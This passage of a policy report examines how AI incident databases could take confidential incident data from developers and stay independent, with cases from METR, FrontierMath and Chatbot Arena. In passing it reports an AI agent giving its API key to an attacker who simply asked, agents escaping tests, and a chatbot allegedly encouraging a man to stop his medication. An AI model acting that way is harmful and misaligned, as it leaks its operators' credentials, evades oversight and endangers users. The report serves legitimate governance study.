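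Coarser fields are the best of these remedies for individual records. For totals, the database can limit comparisons to companies that took part in both quarters, and add newcomers in groups of three or more. But three frontier developers are unlikely to join at once. A developer that joins alone should accept that others may work out its count, and rely on the limits on how members may use the information.

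Staff can also identify a company by denying that the others were involved. METR's confidentiality policy warns that confirming a lack of access "reveals information by exclusion". If only four developers share data and an analyst tells a journalist that a case did not come from three of them, the journalist knows that it came from the fourth. Analysts should refuse every question about which company a case came from, using the same words each time.

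### Security and deletion

METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive. The right-hand column lists what an incident database might hold at each level.

| METR's category | What METR puts in it | What a database might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that anyone can read | Public entries |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models, and keys to those models | Drafts based on news reports |
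| Sensitive model access | Output from private models, hidden reasoning, and keys to models without safeguards | Transcripts and excerpts of reasoning |
| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | Full records for named analysts |

METR puts internal incidents in the top category, so a database that signs an agreement would receive the kind of data METR protects most strictly.

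METR had two security incidents in 2026, which it regards as near misses. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the server's AI-written software silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that gives a program access to a model, and used it for three weeks. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and because there was no bill that could have reached a spending limit.

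In May attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, using AI agents for much of the work, and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to query unpublished data. The database behind the viewer should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers never discovered the flaw and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

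METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems. METR could afford this, but the AIID has what McGregor calls a "tight budget", and its site accepts submissions from anyone. A database like that should keep confidential records on a separate system, give access to two or three people, and refuse any data it does not need. Somebody should also regularly check what is on the public server, because sensitive records can be misplaced even when they are labelled, as happened at METR.

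The same limits should apply to the database's contractors. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that also handles data from AI developers. The attackers got in through compromised LiteLLM software and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Some AI companies were reconsidering their contracts with Mercor. The agreement should require the database to get the developer's consent before passing confidential records to a contractor, and to report any suspected breach within 24 hours.

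The database could keep full records indefinitely for research, delete them as soon as it publishes, or keep them for a fixed period. Keeping them for six months after publication would leave time for corrections and limit what a thief could take. If a court orders the database to hand over records for a lawsuit it isn't a party to, it must not delete them. The agreement should require the database to tell the developer about such an order promptly, if the law allows, so that the developer can object.

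METR logs and reviews slips and near misses in handling confidential information. If an incident database keeps a similar log and it is still empty after a year, the staff probably aren't using it.

### Corrections

A company's first explanation of an incident may be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) promised updates if any details changed, and in September the company withdrew some of its claims. If the database silently replaces old text, readers who relied on the first version won't know it has changed. Keeping a dated list of changes avoids this and takes little more work.

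Each side should tell the other within ten business days of learning that a record is wrong. The duty should apply whether the correction makes the incident look more or less serious. If nearly all of Company A's corrections make its incidents look less serious, the editors should ask it to review the original logs again.

### Review before publication

The developer can have a right to check a draft for secrets and errors, or a right of approval. The first could read:

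> The Developer has ten business days before publication to review a draft entry. It may identify factual errors, with evidence, and any information listed in Schedule 1. The Database will remove Schedule 1 information and will decide on all other changes. If the Developer does not reply within that period, the Database may publish the entry.

Schedule 1 would list trade secrets, security details that could help an attacker, and personal data. A right of approval could read:

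> The Database will not publish an entry that uses the Developer's information until the Developer has approved the text in writing.

If the developer has a right of approval and does not reply, the database can't publish, whereas under a right to check it publishes after ten business days.

Approval may persuade a nervous developer to share more, but a database whose purpose is publication should avoid it. If it has no choice, it should limit approval to confidential information, set a date after which silence counts as consent, and tell readers about the arrangement on every affected entry. It should also get any promise not to interfere with its conclusions written into the contract. Under either version, the contract should add:

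> Nothing in this agreement restricts facts that the Database obtains from another source.

A developer's right to check a report before publication can influence the text, even if the developer has no right to approve it. METR showed its post about its own security incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes after their feedback. A database should log every comment it receives. If a developer comments often on tone and rarely on facts, it may be using the review as a right of approval.

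### Redaction and how readers learn of it

A database can remove text without telling anyone, mark each gap, or publish a general statement about what is missing. METR's pilot report both marked gaps and included a general statement. Because people search a database for particular facts, the database should mark every gap in the field where it occurs and give the reason, such as "withheld by developer: security detail".

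Sometimes the mark itself gives something away. "Name of unreleased model withheld" tells readers that the developer has one. The two sides can then agree on vaguer wording, as METR and OpenAI tried to do for the Hugging Face report. If they can't agree, the database should have a right to publish this sentence without permission:

> The Developer withheld information that the editors consider important to this entry.

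The list of reasons for redaction must not include embarrassment. When a developer redacts the same field in many records, the editors should check whether Schedule 1 covers those redactions. They could publish a yearly count of each developer's redactions by reason.

### Money

The simplest option is for the developer to pay no fee, as in METR's assessments. But a database without METR's donors may be unable to afford the security a developer demands.

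Gekker and colleagues suggest membership fees, which are standard for exchanges in other sectors and prevent companies from benefiting without contributing. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, in Tech Policy Press, describes a common fund that frontier companies would pay into and that the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. With a fund, no payment would be tied to a particular assessment, but the Forum's members are the companies that the assessors would examine.

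In January 2026 McGregor offered sponsors from the compliance industry "direct input into the development of the database". A developer should not get the same input, because it could then influence the categories that editors use for its own incidents.

If the database charges developers, every signatory should pay the same published fee a year in advance, with no refund for leaving early. The database should be able to lose any one developer's fee without laying off staff. If it can't, it should reduce the fee or find other income before the next renewal.

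### Exit

Allowing silent exits, as METR did in its pilot, might attract a cautious developer, but it would hide departures from readers. A fair compromise would keep negotiations private and make every exit public once the agreement has taken effect:

> Either party may leave with 60 days' notice. The Database will publish the date of exit. Duties concerning earlier incidents and confidential information will continue.

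If a developer left the agreement, its published entries would stay online. The database should also plan for the effect on its totals. If Company A left and the quarterly total fell from 52 to 37, readers could work out Company A's count.

A developer can also stop sending reports without formally leaving, so the database should publish the date of each developer's last contribution. If Company A contributed nothing for a long time while newspapers reported break-ins by its AI agents, that would suggest it had left in practice.

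### Disputes

Courts can issue binding orders, but a small database could go bankrupt from a lawsuit even if the database won. Arbitration is private and usually quicker, though it can still be expensive. The two sides could name one independent referee in advance to settle disputes over corrections or redactions. The referee would see the disputed passage in confidence and decide within ten business days, while the database published the rest of the entry.

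The developer will probably insist on the right to ask a court to block the release of a trade secret. The database can accept this if the contract limits any court order to the disputed passage. The database also needs a cap on damages that its insurance can cover. Company A is unlikely to accept the AIID's usual $100 limit for a leak of confidential records, and the AIID could not survive unlimited liability.

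A yearly summary of disputes and their outcomes would help outsiders judge whether the process works. If the database always gives in before the referee decides, it probably cannot afford to use the dispute clause.

### Publishing the agreement

The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how Frontier Model Forum members implement and use their agreement. A database could publish its whole contract, publish a summary, or state only that a contract exists. A summary would protect confidential details, but readers could not check whether it left out a right of approval.

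The database should publish the agreement when it takes effect, leaving out only security arrangements and the names of individual staff. It should secure the right to do so before receiving any data, much as METR got OpenAI's consent at the outset to describe the scope and terms of its investigation. The agreement should also rule out unpublished side agreements and require the database to publish any amendment within ten business days. If the developer wants to keep a clause secret, the database should at least publish the clause's subject and say who asked for secrecy.

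## What sharing does to independence and credibility

A database can sign a carefully drafted agreement and still publish a collection that misleads its readers. An arrangement with a developer can change a collection by four routes:

- **Selection:** the developer influences which incidents enter.
- **Description:** the developer's account shapes how editors explain an incident.
- **Money:** the editors come to depend on someone with an interest in the results.
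- **Access:** the editors hold back because they fear losing the data.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that companies can shape what the public knows about their products without committing fraud or breaking any scientific rule.

### Which incidents enter

Suppose Developer A has 200 incidents in a year and shares 60% of them, while Developer B has 100 and shares 10%. The database receives 120 incidents from A and 10 from B. Because A shares six times as large a proportion of its incidents, a reader would think A had 12 times as many as B, when it had twice as many.

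Selective reporting can make the safer of two companies look worse. If company A had 100 incidents and shared 60% of them, while company B had 200 and shared 10%, the database would show 60 incidents for A and 20 for B. If A's lawyers then cut its sharing rate to 30%, its count would halve without any change in its products.

Public sources alone might give a better comparison. If journalists found a fifth of each company's incidents, the original example would give 40 against 20, the correct ratio. Journalists don't cover companies equally, since a mistake by ChatGPT is bigger news than the same mistake by an obscure product, but at least developers don't choose the cases. A database should therefore count developer-supplied incidents separately.

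Sharing can also change which kinds of incidents a database contains. A developer can more easily share a case of an agent escaping a test than a conversation with a suicidal user. If developers had sent the AIID 150 agent escapes on top of its 148 new incidents for May to July 2026, agents would have seemed to be the main danger, regardless of how much chatbot users were being harmed.

There is some evidence of a similar pattern in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Authors with ties to technology companies were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms. The researchers could not establish that the companies caused this difference.

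### Estimating what is missing

Editors can estimate how much a developer withholds by comparing its list with their own. Suppose they know of 80 incidents at Developer C from public sources. C shares 60 incidents, and 24 of those are among the 80.

C has therefore shared 24 of the 80 public cases, or 30%. If it shared the same proportion of all its incidents, the 60 it sent are 30% of the total, so the total is 200. As a formula:

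total ≈ public cases × shared cases ÷ cases on both lists = 80 × 60 ÷ 24 = 200

Biologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate animal populations. Together the two lists contain 116 different incidents (80 + 60 − 24), so about 84 are on neither.

The method fails if C mainly shares what the public already knows. Suppose C still has 200 incidents and still shares 60, but 48 of them are already public:

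| | C shares evenly | C favours public cases |
|---|---|---|
| Public cases | 80 | 80 |
| Shared cases | 60 | 60 |
| Cases on both lists | 24 | 48 |
| Apparent sharing rate | 30% | 60% |
| Estimated total | 200 | 100 |
| True total | 200 | 200 |
| Different incidents the database knows of | 116 | 92 |

Because C favours public cases, it appears to share twice as much and to have half as many incidents, but it has shared only 12 of the 120 incidents that the public did not know about. This can happen without C intending it, because a serious incident is more likely both to reach the press and to meet the developer's own threshold for sharing. The estimated number of incidents will therefore often be too low.

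Other errors push the estimate up. If C removes so many details that the editors fail to match six of the 24 common cases, the estimate rises to about 267. Chance also shifts the estimate. With a true total of 200 and even sharing, the overlap would usually be between 18 and 30 cases, which gives estimates from 160 to about 267.

The editors should finish their public list before they open the developer's. Otherwise a shared case may prompt them to search for a news story about it, which would increase the overlap between the lists. Both lists also need to use the same definition of an incident and cover the same dates. A third list, perhaps from hospitals or police forces, would help show whether the developer's list over-represents public cases.

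### How the editors describe an incident

A harmful event usually has several causes, and a company can draw attention to the ones outside its control. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research into the link between inactivity and obesity. Facebook produced a study that attributed polarisation more to users than to its algorithm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction" and note that the research may be sound and even important.

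In an incident record, the same shift would turn "the safeguard stopped working in a long conversation" into "the user got around the safeguard". Both descriptions can be true of one event, but an editor who has only the developer's logs and explanation will probably write the second. Separate fields for the user's actions and the product's failure would make it visible when the failure had been left out.

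Editors can also apply uneven standards of evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) compare studies of Facebook by its parent company, Meta. In a study of well-being, a benefit counted as statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong arising by chance, was below 0.1. A study of the 2020 US election by Meta and outside researchers found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the well-being study's standard.

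The correction was good practice, but Meta used a looser standard for a benefit than for a possible harm. A database would make the same mistake if it demanded proof that a chatbot contributed to an injury but accepted the developer's word that an update had fixed the fault.

Claims about repairs need particular care because developers tend to act when a problem is at its worst. Facebook employees reported a substantial fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts in 2020. But hate speech had risen during that year's protests and then declined across all platforms, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook research on interventions that had failed. If developers tell a database only about successful repairs, its records will also make repairs look more successful than they are.

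### Who pays

On 25 January 2026, McGregor's offer to sponsors from the compliance industry began a one-year trial. The next day Trustible (2026), which sells AI governance software, announced that it was leading the first cohort. Trustible's customers can read AIID reports in its software and get an alert when a new incident involves a model or vendor they use.

Trustible promised to have no role in editorial decisions and no influence over which incidents the AIID logs or how editors evaluate them. The "direct input" McGregor offered sponsors is compatible with that promise if they advise only on matters like data formats and alerts, but not if they help design the categories, because a category can determine whether an event looks like a product failure or a user's mistake. The Responsible AI Collaborative could settle the question by publishing each sponsor's requests. Neither announcement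 gives the amount of Trustible's payment.

A compliance company's interest differs from a developer's because it probably sells more software when customers worry about AI, so it gains if the database grows and the incidents look alarming. Readers should watch for pressure to include weak cases as well as to leave out embarrassing ones.

The Digital Safety Research Institute also provides "substantial support" to the AIID, according to the database's *About* page, which lists several of the institute's engineers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended a $100,000 grant to maintain the database. Trustible named no other members of the first cohort, and no frontier developer appears to have announced a sponsorship. The Collaborative links to its Form 990, the annual return that US non-profits file. The form gives total income, but the public version generally does not have to name donors.

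#### Does industry money change findings?

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper on research into language technology, cites ample evidence that studies funded by drug companies tend to favour those companies. It also cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely as studies with no industry funding to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

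A company can get this result without asking anyone to change a conclusion, by funding scientists whose methods and opinions already suit it. Similarly, a developer could share incident data with whichever database defines harm most narrowly. The developer's data could then make that database the most detailed and most widely cited, even if its editors remained completely honest.

For technology research, the evidence is more about ties, topics and attention than about altered findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of the 295 articles they examined had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but readers could identify a tie in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a competing interest by the researchers' criteria. The researchers counted past collaboration with a company's employees as a tie, so the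 figures do not mean that companies paid for half the research. Journals' disclosure rules evidently did not inform readers of most of these ties.

The articles with ties received roughly twice as much attention as the others. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) likewise found that industry-funded AI papers had growing citation impact and were more insular in what they cited. Better data or better-known authors could explain some of this. Nobody appears to have tested whether a developer's money changes incident records, so the medical evidence is a reason for caution but can't be used to estimate the size of any effect.

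The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute accepts no cash from frontier developers or their executives, but it does take free model credits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Its head, Miles Brundage, has also raised the idea of a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select".

### Fear of losing access

METR has admitted that its need for good relations with developers made it more reluctant to contest redactions. A database's editors might become similarly reluctant to challenge developers, and readers would find this harder to detect than a biased sample, because an editor who decides not to ask an awkward question leaves no redaction or deleted record.

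The study of social media research suggests how a field can come to depend on a few trusted people. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie to industry, but nearly all of those who had published at least six articles on social media in the leading journals did. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up each author's years of funding from, or collaboration with, each company, the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Companies may seek out the best researchers, and these figures do not show that anyone softened a finding. But few equally prominent researchers without industry ties are available to check the work of those who have them.

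Among 80 academic editors, 34% also had at least one disclosable tie, and none of the published articles disclosed these ties. Editors with ties sometimes handled papers by their own recent co-authors, but the study found no independent editor who did. An incident database should therefore publish its editors' ties to developers and assign a developer's records to someone without such ties.

An incident database should limit how much it relies on any single company. If 10 of 150 new records depend on Developer A's data, the editors can risk a dispute with A, but if 100 do, losing A would damage the whole collection. The editors could publish the share of new records that depends on each developer, so that readers can see this dependence grow, and list the questions that a developer declined to answer.

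### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed that it scored about 25% on the benchmark. In a new version of its paper that day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for supporting FrontierMath. Earlier versions had not mentioned this support.

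In January 2025 a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Fortune soon covered the dispute in Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised under the post. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who funded the benchmark or that OpenAI had access to much of it, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the main terms:

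- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- It has the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would keep from it.
- Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

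The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch admitted that it had not done this systematically.

Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One commenter urged him to get that in writing, but a mathematician who had contributed problems doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI complied. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by testing many experimental models on them and keeping the changes that raised the score. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would own and see even the 50 held-out problems. His objection has some merit, because a company that can read a problem can pay someone to solve it.

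None of this showed that OpenAI had cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The secrecy still did harm, because readers who saw the score in December could not take OpenAI's access into account.

Epoch has since become much more open. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch's *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, as well as paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch promises to disclose any sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, and asks before each partnership whether it will have full editorial independence.

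Epoch continued to work with OpenAI, and its *Funders* page lists a FrontierMath data audit with the company in 2026. In June that year, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Few outsiders could have found these errors while the problems were private. Outsiders would also struggle to find errors in an incident database's confidential records, so the database should let an independent reviewer check a sample of them.

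### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by showing people two anonymous answers to the same question and asking which is better. It calculates each model's score from these votes, allowing for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that Chatbot Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper disclosed this. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper.

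"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticized Chatbot Arena for letting a company test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

Publishing only the highest of several test scores inflates results because each score depends partly on luck. Suppose chance typically moves a model's score up or down by 10 points. On average, a single test will give the right score, but if a company tests ten identical copies and publishes the highest score, it will be about 15 points too high.

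Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. Arena was right, but a company that can choose the higher score benefits from that noise.

The two sides disagreed more about the size of the effect. The paper estimates a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrived. It also argued that helping a company find its best model is useful, which is fair if the company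 releases the version it tested.

Singh and colleagues also objected to how much data the large companies received. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. In an experiment, adding arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that this result does not apply to the live leaderboard because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions.

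Arena denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories during the period they studied. Perhaps the policy was open to everyone but mainly useful to companies with many models to test.

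Arena made some of the changes its critics wanted. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It keeps a public list of retired models and has logged changes to its methods since July 2025. But companies may still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also allows this. Singh and colleagues had called for every score to be published permanently.

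Meanwhile, companies on the leaderboard, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, have become Arena's customers, as Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Arena introduced a paid evaluation service in September 2025 and reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). These commercial ties give critics another reason to ask for every score, though they do not show that Arena favours its customers.

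An incident database would repeat the leaderboard's problem if it let a developer submit a case, see how the editors classified it and then withdraw it. The developer could submit 20 cases and withdraw the eight that the editors rated most severe, so readers would see only 12 fairly mild incidents. To prevent this, the database should count every submitted case in its totals, even when the details stay confidential.

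### What a collection loses without inside data

A database that refused developers' data would avoid all these pressures and be independent, but its records could still be shallow or wrong. McGregor argues that the companies are best placed to explain a failure. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, depended on OpenAI's transcripts.

Public sources have their own selection problem, so a database does not become more neutral by refusing to look at chatbot transcripts. Injured people and their lawyers have reason to blame the product, and journalists prefer dramatic cases. If a lawsuit alleges that a chatbot encouraged a man to stop his medication, database staff without the transcript can only record the allegation. The full conversation might confirm it, or show that the chatbot told him three times to call his doctor.

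A developer's internal data is worth including if readers can separate it from the rest of the record. The database's editors could keep a version of each record that relies only on public sources and add the developer's information as a labelled layer. Researchers could then check whether a result changed when they left that layer out. If the developer withdrew from the agreement or turned out to have misled the editors, the public version would remain.

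### A checklist for readers

A reader can answer most of these questions from a collection's website, its published agreements and its funders' announcements. A hidden funder or a developer's right of approval should be a more serious concern than an out-of-date biography. The right-hand column contains answers for the AIID as of November 2026.

| Question | Warning sign | The AIID |
|---|---|---|
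| Can you tell where each fact came from? | Developers' claims appear as the editors' own findings | Records link to their sources and use words like "allegedly" |
| Do the same published rules decide what enters for every developer? | Editors negotiate the rules with each company | The editors' guide is public |
| Can you tell how much each developer withholds? | The collection ranks companies by raw counts | No, and the editors warn against treating counts as safety rates |
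| Can a developer withdraw a case after seeing its classification? | Withdrawn cases disappear from the totals | The terms let the Collaborative delete submitted content without notice |
| Can a developer stop or change an entry? | It has a right of approval, or the agreement is secret | No known agreement gives a developer this right |
| Who pays, and how much? | The collection names funders only after a complaint | Trustible is a named sponsor, but its fee is not public |
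| Can funders influence the categories? | Sponsors help to design fields that affect their own business | Trustible promised to stay out of editorial decisions, but the limits of sponsors' "direct input" are unclear |
| Do the staff and board disclose their ties? | Biographies are missing or old | Biographies are public, but Helen Toner's still lists her as an OpenAI director, a post she left in 2023. She has no governance role at the AIID |
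| Can you see corrections and who asked for them? | Text changes without a note | The guide requires open correction, but there appears to be no public log of developers' requests |
| Could the collection continue if a developer left? | One company supplies most of the data or money | Yes, because it relies mainly on public sources |
| Can outsiders repeat the analysis? | Only the staff and developers can see the records | Anyone can download weekly snapshots |
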